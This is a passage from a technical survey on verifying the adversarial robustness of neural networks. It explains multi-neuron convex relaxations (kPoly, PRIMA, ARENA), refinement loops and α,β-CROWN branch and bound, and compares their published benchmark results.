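Quantitative robustness also means less for images than for aircraft data. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, so narrowing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixel intervals by 1% leaves less than 0.04% of the volume. A tool could certify that more than 99.9% of the box gets the right label while the uncertified part still spans 99% of each pixel's interval. That is reassuring if the perturbations are random, but an attacker would search the remaining 0.04%.

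Kotha and colleagues measured how much of the excess volume comes from the relaxation. They used 40 linear constraints to enclose the set of inputs that a small network accepts as familiar. With exact MILP bounds, the enclosing region was 1.47 times as large as the true set, because the true set is not convex. With INVPROP, it was 4.39 times as large but took 4 seconds to compute instead of 1,562. Splitting the input space into four parts and running INVPROP on each reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

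Splitting the box can also let refinement progress again after it stalls. If we split at x1 = 0 in the example p + q − x1 < 1.5, the relaxation allows a violation only for x1 ≥ 0.5 in one half and only for x1 ≤ −0.5 in the other. One round in each half then lowers the bound to 1.4, which proves the property.

Zhou and colleagues combine their fast tightening of the input box with repeated splitting, so that the verifier removes already verified inputs from each part. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, this reduced the number of parts the verifier examined from 7.2 million to 3.1 million. Directly tightening hidden neurons with the same constraints reduced the number further, to 1.5 million, but increased the total time from 151 to 169 seconds.

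## Constraints over several neurons and several labels: kPoly, PRIMA and ARENA

DeepSRGR stalls on the property p + q − x1 < 1.5, where p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), although the inequality p + q ≤ x1 + 1 proves it. No triangle implies this inequality, because each triangle constrains only one ReLU. A verifier can compute such multi-neuron constraints automatically. kPoly and PRIMA add them to the network's LP, and ARENA uses them inside the spurious-region loop.

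### An inequality over two ReLUs

Write s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2 for the two pre-activations, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly can show that s and t are never both large by bounding their sum and difference as well as the neurons themselves. Since s + t = 2·x1 and s − t = 2·x2, back-substitution gives

s + t ≤ 2, s − t ≤ 2, t − s ≤ 2 and −s − t ≤ 2.

Now split the allowed pairs (s, t) by sign. Each ReLU is linear on each of the four pieces:

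| Piece | p | q | 2p + 2q − s − t |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 | s | t | s + t |
| s ≥ 0, t ≤ 0 | s | 0 | s − t |
| s ≤ 0, t ≥ 0 | 0 | t | t − s |
| s ≤ 0, t ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −s − t |

The last column is at most 2 on every piece. A linear inequality that holds on all the pieces also holds on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, because the hull consists of mixtures of their points. So

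2p + 2q − s − t ≤ 2

is a valid constraint for the LP. Substituting s + t = 2·x1 turns it into p + q ≤ x1 + 1.

The triangles allow p = q = 1.5 at s = t = 1, where the left side is 4. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) attributes the loss to single-neuron bounds using a separate worst-case perturbation for each neuron. In this example, p is largest at x1 = x2 = 1 and q is largest at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so no input maximizes both.

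The hull here has five faces: the four lower lines p ≥ 0, p ≥ s, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ t, and the joint inequality. The triangles' upper lines are redundant. For example, adding q ≥ 0 and q ≥ t gives 2q ≥ t, and combining this with the joint inequality gives the upper line for p, p ≤ 0.5·s + 1.

All of the gain comes from the bounds on s + t and s − t. With only the intervals for s and t, the verifier would have to allow s = t = 2, where the left side is 4, and the hull would be no tighter than the two triangles.

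### kPoly

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, turned this construction into a verifier called kPoly. For each layer it does the following:

1. It sorts the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles and divides them into separate groups of k, so that the neurons with the largest triangles are together.
2. For each group, DeepPoly bounds every sum of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That gives 3^k − 1 bounds, or 26 for a group of three.
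3. It splits the resulting region by sign into 2^k pieces and computes their exact convex hull, which has 2k dimensions.
4. It adds the hull's inequalities to the LP for the network.

Computing the exact hull is practical only for two or three neurons. For groups of five, kPoly computes the hulls of all ten triples in the group and uses their inequalities together.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sum p + 2q. DeepPoly and an LP with full triangles both give an upper bound of 5. With the joint inequality, the LP gives 4, which is exact.

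They also measured the volume of the box that encloses the ten output scores of the 9×200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015. It was 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs of neurons and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, so each score's interval was on average about 5 times narrower with pairs than with triangles, and about 8 times narrower with triples.

### How PRIMA approximates the hulls

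Computing exact hulls is slow, which limits how many groups a verifier can handle. According to Müller and colleagues, a standard algorithm needs several minutes for one group of four ReLUs, while PRIMA approximates that hull in less than 50 milliseconds. They found it best to use the saved time to handle many small groups, and all their experiments used groups of three.

PRIMA's groups also overlap, unlike kPoly's. PRIMA divides a layer's neurons into sets of 50 or 100 and chooses triples within each set, limiting how many neurons any two triples may share. It processed about 400 triples to verify one MNIST image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons.

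PRIMA also avoids computing the hull of all the pieces at once. It adds one output at a time, which keeps most of the work in fewer dimensions. For p and q, it first takes the two pieces with s ≤ 0 and computes their hull in the three variables s, t and q. This gives the upper face

2q ≤ 2 + s + t.

The two pieces with s ≥ 0 give 2q ≤ 2 − s + t. PRIMA then adds the other output, p, which equals 0 on the first half and s on the second. Both inequalities become 2p + 2q − s − t ≤ 2, so it holds on both halves and therefore on their hull.

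PRIMA approximates when it joins two halves. It works on the dual problem, where the two halves become shapes to intersect and every point of the intersection corresponds to a valid inequality for the hull. The corners of the intersection give the tightest inequalities. An exact algorithm adds the constraints one by one, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. PRIMA instead adds them all at once. It draws a line from every corner that satisfies all the new constraints to every corner that violates one, and records where the line first meets a new constraint.

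This can miss some corners of the intersection. PRIMA leaves out the inequality corresponding to each missed corner, so the approximate hull may be larger than the true one but still contains it. The method is exact in up to three dimensions. For triples on the 5×100 network, it was on average 200 times faster than the exact algorithm, and its hulls were only a few percent larger in volume.

The same procedure works for other activation functions if it splits their input range into intervals with tight linear bounds. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle, PRIMA narrowed the average range of possible angles from 19.63° to 16.54° at ε = 2/255.

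### Cuts for one neuron and its inputs

PRIMA finds no joint constraint in Example A, because it groups only unstable neurons and the example has only one. It therefore misses the inequality that makes the bound exact, y1 ≤ x1 + 1, which links one ReLU to the inputs of its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives all inequalities of this kind for a neuron whose inputs range over a box.

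For y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1], there are two:

y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ 1 − x2.

The average of these inequalities is the upper line of the triangle, y1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. The triangle keeps only this average because the triangle depends on the inputs only through x1 − x2. At x1 = x2 = −1, the average allows y1 = 1, but the first inequality allows only y1 = 0. With more inputs, this gap between the upper bounds can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

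The number of these inequalities can be enormous. For a neuron with 100 inputs it can exceed 10^30, so no LP can contain them all. But a verifier can find the most violated one for a given point without listing them:

1. For each input, compute how far the point has moved from the end of the interval where that input makes the weighted sum smallest, as a fraction of the interval's width.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first.
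3. Start with every input at the end that makes the sum largest, and move them one by one to the opposite end, in sorted order, until the sum would become negative.
4. The inputs moved before that, together with the one that would make the sum negative, determine the inequality.

At x1 = x2 = −1, the fractions are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Moving x1 reduces the sum from 2 to 0, and moving x2 as well would make it −2, so the search selects y1 ≤ x1 + 1. A refined version of the search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

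Two verifiers use this search. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to an LP as needed. FastC2V uses only back-substitution. It finds the point where the current bound is attained, replaces the upper lines that are loose there, and runs again. On Example A, the first pass gives a bound of −0.5 at x1 = x2 = −1. The second uses y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and gives the exact minimum, 0.5.

The cuts can replace the joint constraints for some bounds but not for others. Adding the cuts p ≤ 1 + x2 and q ≤ 1 − x2 gives p + q ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. But at x1 = x2 = 0 the cuts still allow p = q = 1, so they cannot prove p + q − x1 < 1.5.

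### What the constraints gain

The table combines results from Singh and colleagues and from Müller and colleagues on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Each entry gives the number of images verified and the average time per image. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of robust images. The networks have their older names, so 6×100 is the network with five hidden layers.

| Network | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Upper limit |
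|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160, 0.3 s | 312, 310 s | 441, 307 s | 429, 137 s | 510, 159 s | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182, 0.4 s | 304, 411 s | 369, 171 s | 384, 759 s | 428, 301 s | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292, 0.5 s | 341, 570 s | 574, 187 s | 601, 403 s | 690, 224 s | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259, 0.9 s | 316, 860 s | 506, 464 s | 528, 3,451 s | 624, 395 s | 911 |
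| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 980 | 158, 3 s | 179, 707 s | 347, 477 s | – | – | – |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 711, 21 s | 648, 285 s | 736, 40 s | 771, 102 s | 775, 11 s | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359, 4 s | 347, 716 s | 399, 86 s | 398, 105 s | 446, 13 s | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 631 | 421, 43 s | 305, 592 s | 459, 346 s | – | 483, 176 s | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 290 | 243, 12 s | 243, 27 s | 245, 91 s | – | 249, 64 s | 290 |

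PRIMA verified the most images on every network where it ran. On the four fully connected networks, it verified 44 to 96 more images than the better of kPoly and OptC2V. The differences are smaller on the last four networks, whose training made them easier to verify. The times come from different machines, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

These totals don't show how much the multi-neuron constraints contribute. On the fully connected networks, kPoly and PRIMA also refine individual neurons with LPs and MILPs. Both start from DeepPoly, while RefineZono starts from DeepZ, so kPoly's lead over RefineZono combines the effects of at least two improvements.

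The clearest test of the constraints alone is on MNIST ConvSmall, where kPoly does not refine individual neurons. Singh and colleagues ran it on 100 images with different constraints in the final LP. Triangles alone verified 20 images, in 9 seconds each on average, and joint constraints verified 35. DeepPoly verified about 16 per 100 on the larger sample, so most of the gain over DeepPoly came from the joint constraints, not from the triangle's second lower line. The choice of which neurons to group hardly mattered on this network, since kPoly still verified 34 images when neurons were grouped at random instead of by triangle area.

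In another test, on 100 images and the 5×100 network, Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA's hulls with exact ones. Without neuron refinement, both verified the same number of images, but PRIMA's took an eighth of the total time because they have about a quarter as many inequalities. With neuron refinement, PRIMA's hulls cut the time by 70% and verified 3% more images, which Müller and colleagues attribute to tighter neuron bounds. Because each hull has fewer inequalities and takes less time to compute, PRIMA can cover more groups and find more varied constraints. Neither test compares neuron refinement with and without joint constraints on a fully connected network, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gain on such networks.

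Larger groups cannot remove all of the loss. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that for any fixed convex relaxation, however much computation it uses, and any error threshold, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation's error exceeds the threshold.

### Joint constraints in the spurious-region loop

Zhong and colleagues built ARENA on DeepSRGR's loop and made three main changes to it.

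ARENA's first change is to add PRIMA's constraints to the LPs. It lists a layer's unstable neurons and groups them in threes, with each group sharing one neuron with the next. With p + q ≤ x1 + 1 in the LP, no point can satisfy p + q − x1 ≥ 1.5, so the first feasibility test proves the property on which DeepSRGR stalls.

The joint constraints and the refinement loop also improve each other's results. A joint constraint cuts off points that violate the property, which narrows the conditional intervals. In the next round, PRIMA then splits a smaller region by sign, which gives tighter joint constraints.

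### Ruling out several labels at once

The second change saves time by handling several labels together. DeepSRGR handles them one at a time because an LP cannot express an "or" between their regions. ARENA replaces the "or" with the convex hull of the regions, which linear inequalities can describe.

Zhong and colleagues demonstrate this on their three-label network, for which DeepPoly's lower bound on both score differences is −0.2. Let o1 be the score of the right label. DeepPoly gives o1 in [0.8, 4.8] and the other scores, o2 and o3, in [0, 2]. A violation means o1 ≤ o2 or o1 ≤ o3. The hull of these two regions satisfies

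o1 ≤ o2 + o3 and o1 ≤ 2,

besides the lower bound on o1 and the intervals of o2 and o3. ARENA adds these inequalities to the network's constraints, solves the LPs and runs DeepPoly again. Both score differences are now at least 0.2, so one round rules out both labels.

The hull also contains points where the correct label wins. For example, the regions contain (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), so the hull contains their midpoint (2, 1, 1), where the correct label wins by 1. The bounds are therefore looser than with one label at a time. The second pass gives a lower bound of 0.2 on o1 − o2 with the hull, but 0.7 when the LPs contain only o1 ≤ o2. The proof is still sound, because every input on which either wrong label wins satisfies the hull's inequalities.

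With more labels, ARENA first bounds weighted sums of their scores, using coefficients −1, 0 and 1, as kPoly does for pre-activations. For each region, it adds one "label wins" inequality and lists the corners. It then pools the corners from all the regions and converts them back into inequalities. A batch of five labels involves six scores and 728 initial constraints. Converting between corners and inequalities can take time exponential in the number of scores, so Zhong and colleagues limit batches to five labels.

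### Starting with the largest region

ARENA estimates a region's size in the same way as DeepSRGR. DeepSRGR processes the largest region last, but ARENA processes it first so that it can stop at once if it cannot rule out the hardest label.

This order also shows whether batches are likely to work. In its standard mode, ARENA first tries the hardest label alone. If it rules out that label within two rounds, it handles the remaining labels in batches; otherwise, it tries the next label alone. For some larger networks, a setting makes ARENA use batches from the start.

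When all labels can be ruled out, DeepSRGR's order could still succeed where ARENA's fails, because it gives the hardest label more constraints. Zhong and colleagues did not test the order separately.

### Testing LP solutions as counterexamples

The third change lets ARENA disprove a property. Each LP solution includes values for the inputs, and ARENA runs the network on them. If the network gives them another label, ARENA has found a real counterexample and stops.

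Suppose the property in Example A were y2 − y1 > 0.6, which is false because the true minimum is 0.5. One of the LPs minimises x2 over the region and returns a point with x2 = −1. The true difference is 0.5 at every such point, so the returned point is a real counterexample. For the original property y2 − y1 > 0, no LP can return a real counterexample, and the search continues.

### ARENA's results

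Zhong and colleagues tested ARENA on ten networks and the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, leaving out misclassified images. ARENA decided 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR on average, in comparable or less time, and 16.6% more than PRIMA. The PRIMA figures by network are:

| Network | ε | ARENA: verified | ARENA: counterexamples | ARENA: time | PRIMA: decided | PRIMA: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
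| MNIST 3×100 | 0.028 | 63 | 5 | 88 s | 69 | 124 s |
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.08 | 77 | 7 | 250 s | 55 | 19 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.025 | 45 | 6 | 650 s | 38 | 173 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.023 | 44 | 10 | 1,527 s | 34 | 192 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.016 | 48 | 3 | 1,514 s | 34 | 222 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 43 | 6 | 3,858 s | 29 | 239 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.11 | 69 | 7 | 177 s | 70 | 84 s |
| MNIST ConvMed | 0.1 | 66 | 5 | 1,626 s | 59 | 126 s |
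| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 0.0032 | 31 | 9 | 2,703 s | 20 | 270 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | 0.006 | 31 | 7 | 3,417 s | 30 | 231 s |

In total, ARENA decided 582 images, a third more than PRIMA's 438, so the 16.6% is evidently a difference in percentage points. Its lead of 144 images consists of 81 more proofs and 63 more counterexamples. Counterexamples take much less computation to find than proofs, and an ordinary attack algorithm can look for them without solving any LPs. Counterexamples also account for a good part of ARENA's lead over DeepSRGR, which never reports any.

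The exception is the 3×100 network, where PRIMA decided one more image. Zhong and colleagues found that PRIMA had encoded the ReLUs in two of its three hidden layers exactly. On a network this small, exact encoding does better than refinement with any relaxation.

PRIMA's results in this table probably understate what it can do. Zhong and colleagues ran it on every network with settings that Müller and colleagues had used for one convolutional network. The published settings for fully connected networks refine individual neurons instead. With those settings, PRIMA verified 62% of the first 1,000 images on the 9×200 network at the same radius, in 395 seconds on average. In the table, PRIMA decided 29 of the first 100 images, and ARENA verified 43, taking 3,858 seconds. If the two 9×200 networks are the same, as their names and radius suggest, joint constraints work better here with neuron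 refinement than with the spurious-region loop, and take about a tenth of the time. On the 6×100 network, PRIMA's published result is 51% at a slightly larger radius, compared with 45% for ARENA.

The comparison with DeepSRGR is more reliable, because Zhong and colleagues ran both loops in the same language on the same machine. But it does not show how much of the gain comes from the joint constraints, since ARENA also differs from DeepSRGR in its label order and its use of batches.

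They did test the batches separately on three networks. The table shows the number of images that refinement verified, not counting those that DeepPoly verified by itself, and the average time for those images:

| Labels per batch | 3×100 | 6×100 | 6×200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41, 143 s | 22, 1,414 s | 26, 4,810 s |
| 2 | 39, 145 s | 22, 1,313 s | 23, 2,552 s |
| 3 | 39, 136 s | 22, 1,251 s | 23, 1,828 s |
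| 4 | 39, 125 s | 22, 1,202 s | 23, 1,663 s |
| 5 | 38, 128 s | 22, 1,048 s | 23, 1,297 s |

On the 6×200 network, batches of five labels cut the time from 4,810 to 1,297 seconds but verified three fewer images. A speedup of this size is plausible because ruling out nine labels one by one takes nine sets of rounds, while ruling out one label alone and the rest in two batches takes three. Batches of two had already lost all three images, so larger batches saved time without losing any more.

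On the 3×100 network, refinement with batches also verified two or three fewer images, but it saved hardly any time because each set of rounds is short. The averages leave out images that refinement failed to verify, and batches could affect the time differently for those.

### Later work on hulls and joint constraints

Since PRIMA, much of the work has gone into computing the hulls faster. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, start from the fact that a ReLU is convex, so its flat pieces are already the lower faces of the hull. Their method, WraLU, keeps those and constructs only the upper faces. For each edge on the boundary of a lower face, it looks for a corner such that the plane through both leaves the whole shape on one side. For s, t and p in the earlier example, this gives

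2p ≤ 2 + s + t and 2p ≤ 2 + s − t.

In terms of the inputs, these are p ≤ 1 + x1 and p ≤ 1 + x2, the same inequalities that the 2020 cuts provide.

On random regions, WraLU was up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's method, produced up to 30% fewer constraints, and gave tighter hulls. When Ma and colleagues put it into PRIMA, verification took up to 50% less time, but the number of verified images was comparable. As in the earlier comparison between PRIMA's hulls and exact ones, tighter hulls for the same small groups seem to add few proofs, and the main benefit of a better algorithm is speed.

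Hulls for other activation functions may have more room for improvement. Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, extend the approach to sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling, and report verifying up to 20 more images out of 100 than PRIMA. Computing fewer hulls can also save time. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) chooses groups by estimating the volume of each candidate group's hull, because choosing them by rule of thumb can lead to redundant hull computations.

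Shmuel and Katz avoid hulls altogether. They fix the left side of a joint inequality in advance and compute only the constant on the right. For p and q, one of their inequalities has the form

(p − 0.5·s) + (q − 0.5·t) ≤ d.

The two upper lines give d = 2. The method improves on this by bounding the left side separately for each combination of signs and keeping the largest bound. If both ReLUs are active, the left side is 0.5·s + 0.5·t = x1, which is at most 1. The other three combinations give x2, −x2 and −x1, which are also at most 1, so d = 1. These four bounds recover the joint inequality from the start of this section. The method uses only a few fixed left sides, so in general it can miss faces of the hull.

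Their verifier also combines joint constraints with the negated property, as ARENA does. It repeats DeepPoly, the joint constraints and the LPs for up to ten rounds and stops early if a round changes nothing. Marabou then starts from the resulting bounds and splits the problem into cases.

The selection matters most on deeper networks. On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons and LeakyReLU activations, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of 0, this version of Marabou solved 98 of 100 problems. With DeepPoly alone, Marabou solved 33, and with joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons it solved none within the limit of almost four hours per problem. On several dozen easier problems, DeepPoly alone was faster, because the proofs did not need the extra constraints, which added time.

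## Refinement compared with branch and bound

Marabou refines bounds first and then splits the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on splitting and runs on a GPU. It has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, so it is the natural baseline for refinement methods. It also refines the bounds of hidden neurons with MILPs when the network is small enough, so comparing against it does not fully separate refinement from splitting.

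### How α,β-CROWN splits neurons

α,β-CROWN first bounds every neuron by slope optimisation. If this doesn't prove the property, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each. α,β-CROWN bounds the property in both subproblems, discards those it has proved, and splits the rest again.

Example A needs one split. The difference y2 − y1 is linear in both cases and never falls below 0.5, so two back-substitutions prove the property without a solver.

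Splitting also proves the property p + q − x1 < 1.5, which DeepSRGR cannot prove in any number of rounds. The upper bound starts at 2 and stays at 2 in both halves after a split on p. Splitting q as well gives four cases, in which p + q − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1. None of these exceeds 1, so the proof takes seven bounds (one at the start, two after the first split and four after the second).

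The bound in a subproblem should also use the condition that defines it. In Example B, z = a − 0.5·s, which becomes 0.5·s when the neuron is active. Over the whole box this falls to −1, but only at inputs where the neuron is really inactive. The condition s ≥ 0 rules those inputs out. α,β-CROWN includes it through a multiplier β ≥ 0:

z ≥ 0.5·s − β·s.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −2·|0.5 − β|, which is 0 at β = 0.5. The β in the verifier's name refers to these multipliers, which the verifier optimises by gradient steps along with the slopes α.

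All the subproblems share the same weights, so a GPU can bound many of them together. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on batches of up to 1,024 subproblems with 20 gradient steps each. DeepSRGR can need thousands of LPs per round, and each CPU process solves one at a time.

α,β-CROWN normally keeps its initial bounds for hidden neurons, so a loose interval in layer 2 loosens the bound in every subproblem, and the search has to go deeper.

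### ARENA against two versions of α,β-CROWN

Zhong and colleagues compared ARENA with α,β-CROWN twice, using the versions available in August and November 2022. ARENA ran on a CPU and α,β-CROWN on an RTX A5000 GPU in the same machine. Each entry gives how many of the first 100 images were verified and the average time per image.

| Network | ARENA | α,β-CROWN, August | α,β-CROWN, November |
|---|---|---|---|
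| MNIST 3×100 | 63, 88 s | 54, 25 s | 81, 41 s |
| MNIST 5×100 | 77, 250 s | 53, 49 s | 87, 31 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 69, 177 s | 39, 3 s | 83, 9 s |
| MNIST ConvMed | 66, 1,626 s | 30, 3 s | 82, 7 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 53, 590 s | 49, 4 s | 60, 109 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 45, 650 s | – | 82, 182 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 44, 1,527 s | – | 77, 278 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 48, 1,514 s | – | 87, 313 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 43, 3,858 s | – | 79, 456 s |
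| CIFAR-10 6×500 | 31, 2,703 s | – | 21, 600 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | 31, 3,417 s | – | 36, 284 s |

ARENA verified more images than the August version on all five networks, 328 against 225 in total. The November version verified more images than ARENA on ten of the eleven networks, 775 against 570 in total, and was 2 to 225 times faster. It also found 164 counterexamples, while ARENA found 95. ARENA still verified more images on the CIFAR-10 6×500 network.

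The abstract of the ARENA paper at VMCAI claims an advantage over α,β-CROWN, but this holds only for the August version of α,β-CROWN. The abstract of the longer technical report, which contains both comparisons, claims an advantage only over DeepSRGR and PRIMA.

ARENA's deficit is largest on the MNIST networks 6×100, 9×100, 6×200 and 9×200, where it verified 180 images and α,β-CROWN verified 325. Zhong and colleagues note that the newer version of α,β-CROWN encodes ReLUs exactly with MILPs on these four networks. Splitting on a GPU therefore does not explain its lead there, or at least not by itself. Liao and colleagues' results support this. On 6×100, at a slightly larger radius, α,β-CROWN without MILPs verified only 40% of the images with up to 2,000 seconds for each, close to ARENA's 45%.

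Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. Within three months, the number of images α,β-CROWN verified on MNIST ConvMed rose from 30 to 82, while its average time rose from 3 to 7 seconds.

### Networks on which more time hardly helps

Liao and colleagues tested the limits of branch and bound on networks not trained to be easy to verify. They ran α,β-CROWN with three time limits on six such networks, using the first 100 test images, and added one large residual network (ResNet) trained for verifiability as a reference. The 5×100 network below is the one called 6×100 in the previous table. Each entry gives the share of images left undecided (neither proved robust nor refuted by a counterexample) and the average time.

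| Network | ε | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined α,β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 57%, 7 s | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s |
| MNIST 5×200 | 0.015 | 50%, 7 s | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s |
| MNIST 8×100 | 0.026 | 63%, 7 s | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s |
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.015 | 56%, 7 s | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s |
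| MNIST 6×500 | 0.035 | 53%, 6 s | 50%, 1,002 s | – | 10%, 402 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 28%, 4 s | 20%, 373 s | – | 11%, 417 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 0%, 2 s | 0%, 2 s | – | 0%, 2 s |

On 5×100, raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of verified images from 33% to 40%. On 8×100, raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds verified no more images.

The number of subproblems α,β-CROWN can process grows in proportion to the time, but the number it needs to process can double with each additional neuron it splits. If both halves of every split need further splitting, 200 times more time allows fewer than eight more levels. The unproved images may need many more.

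As with MILPs, a network's size does not predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every image in 2 seconds on the ResNet, which has 107,496 ReLUs, but left half the images undecided on 5×100, which has 500. The ResNet's ease of verification comes with low accuracy, as it classifies only 29% of the images correctly.

Other exact methods also performed poorly. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image on the 5×100 network, Marabou verified 28% of images, while nnenum, which combines over-approximation with splitting, verified 49%, taking almost 5,000 seconds on average.

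Hybrid MILP, the verifier from Liao and colleagues, runs α,β-CROWN for up to 10 seconds per image, or 30 on the two largest of the hard networks, and then solves partial MILPs with the ReLUs that the solution-aware score selects. This reduced the share of undecided images on the hard networks from 20–58% to 8–15%, and the average time per image ranged from 46 to 417 seconds.

Partial MILPs use extra time much more efficiently than continued branch and bound. On 5×100, the partial MILPs settled 44 more images than the 10-second run, taking about 90 seconds for each. Letting α,β-CROWN continue to 2,000 seconds settled seven more, at about four hours each. The advantage narrows on the convolutional CNN-B-Adv network, where the partial MILPs took about an hour for each image they settled.

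Refined α,β-CROWN, which bounds the early layers with full MILPs before it splits, gets much of the same gain. On the two five-layer networks, it can run these MILPs for almost all neurons and leaves about as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP, but takes up to twice as long. On the eight-layer networks, it can run them for only some neurons, and on 8×200 it leaves twice as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP.

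On larger networks, the full MILPs can make verification slower and less successful. Liao and colleagues quote earlier results for CNN-B-Adv on a slightly easier set of images, where ordinary β-CROWN verified 46.5% in 32 seconds, the refined version 27% in 361 seconds, and PRIMA 38% in 344 seconds.

These results show that refinement can succeed where splitting stalls, but not how often, since Liao and colleagues chose mostly networks already known to be hard. Each percentage point also represents only one image. Hybrid MILP's times combine a GPU stage with a stage on 20 CPU threads, and α,β-CROWN ran with the published settings for these networks except for the time limit. α,β-CROWN has since gained other ways to tighten bounds during the search.

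### Passing constraints and bounds between subproblems

A verifier can also combine splitting and refinement inside the search. Each split adds a condition that can tighten other bounds in the same subproblem. If the verifier passes these conditions and bounds on to later subproblems, it does not have to start each one from scratch.

*Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced LayerSAR, which always splits a neuron in the first layer that still has unstable neurons. All earlier ReLUs are linear in that subproblem, so the neuron's input is an exact linear expression in the network's inputs, and the split becomes a linear constraint on them. LayerSAR adds the negated property as another constraint, much as DeepSRGR does, and solves LPs to shrink the input box.

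In Example A, the negated property gives x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3. The split adds x1 ≥ x2 in one subproblem and x1 ≤ x2 in the other. The first subproblem's box shrinks to [−1, 0] × [−1, −0.75] and the second's to [−1, −0.75] × [−1, −2/3]. The network is linear in each subproblem, and one more pass proves the property.

These LPs have only the inputs as variables, so they stay small however deep the network is. Every split also makes at least one more neuron stable, so the number of levels of splitting needed to reach an answer is guaranteed not to exceed the initial number of unstable neurons.

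The number of LPs still grows with the number of inputs, as in DeepSRGR, so LayerSAR shrinks the box only after every few splits.

On 180 ACAS Xu problems, LayerSAR took 188 seconds in total, nnenum took 400, and Neurify, on which Yin and colleagues built LayerSAR, took 21,443 and left five unsolved. Much of the speedup came from the 45 false properties, which LayerSAR refuted in 19 seconds by testing points from the shrunken boxes. On MNIST, LayerSAR proved fewer images robust than nnenum at medium radii because its single-pass bounds are looser.

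In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) cut the input region along a neuron's linear bounds, which may run diagonally. Their tool, DCut, changes the coordinates so that one new axis follows the neuron's expression, and it passes every neuron's bounds on to the subproblems.

DCut's example is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] as x + ReLU(y − x). The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. Halving the ranges of x and y repeatedly may never prove this, because some box always contains points on both sides of the line x = y. DCut splits along that line. In the half with y ≥ x, the analysis in the new coordinates still gives an upper bound of 1.5. DCut then records that the ReLU is active there and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, where x cancels. The output is then y, which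 is at most 1.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of cases, and in one case it needed 17,532 instead of 621,592. ReluVal is an older tool that halves one input range at a time. DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because each of its subproblems requires solving LPs. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with a GPU-based verifier, and they do not guarantee that DCut terminates.

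Refinement on a GPU avoids much of this overhead. The method of Zhou and colleagues can use the conditions from neuron splits as well as the negated property, and it discards a subproblem if these contradict one another. It reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% and is now part of α,β-CROWN. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also applies the main idea of DeepSRGR on the GPU. It repeatedly encloses the inputs that could violate the property, in batches and in combination with splitting.

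### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition gives each verifier the same problems and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

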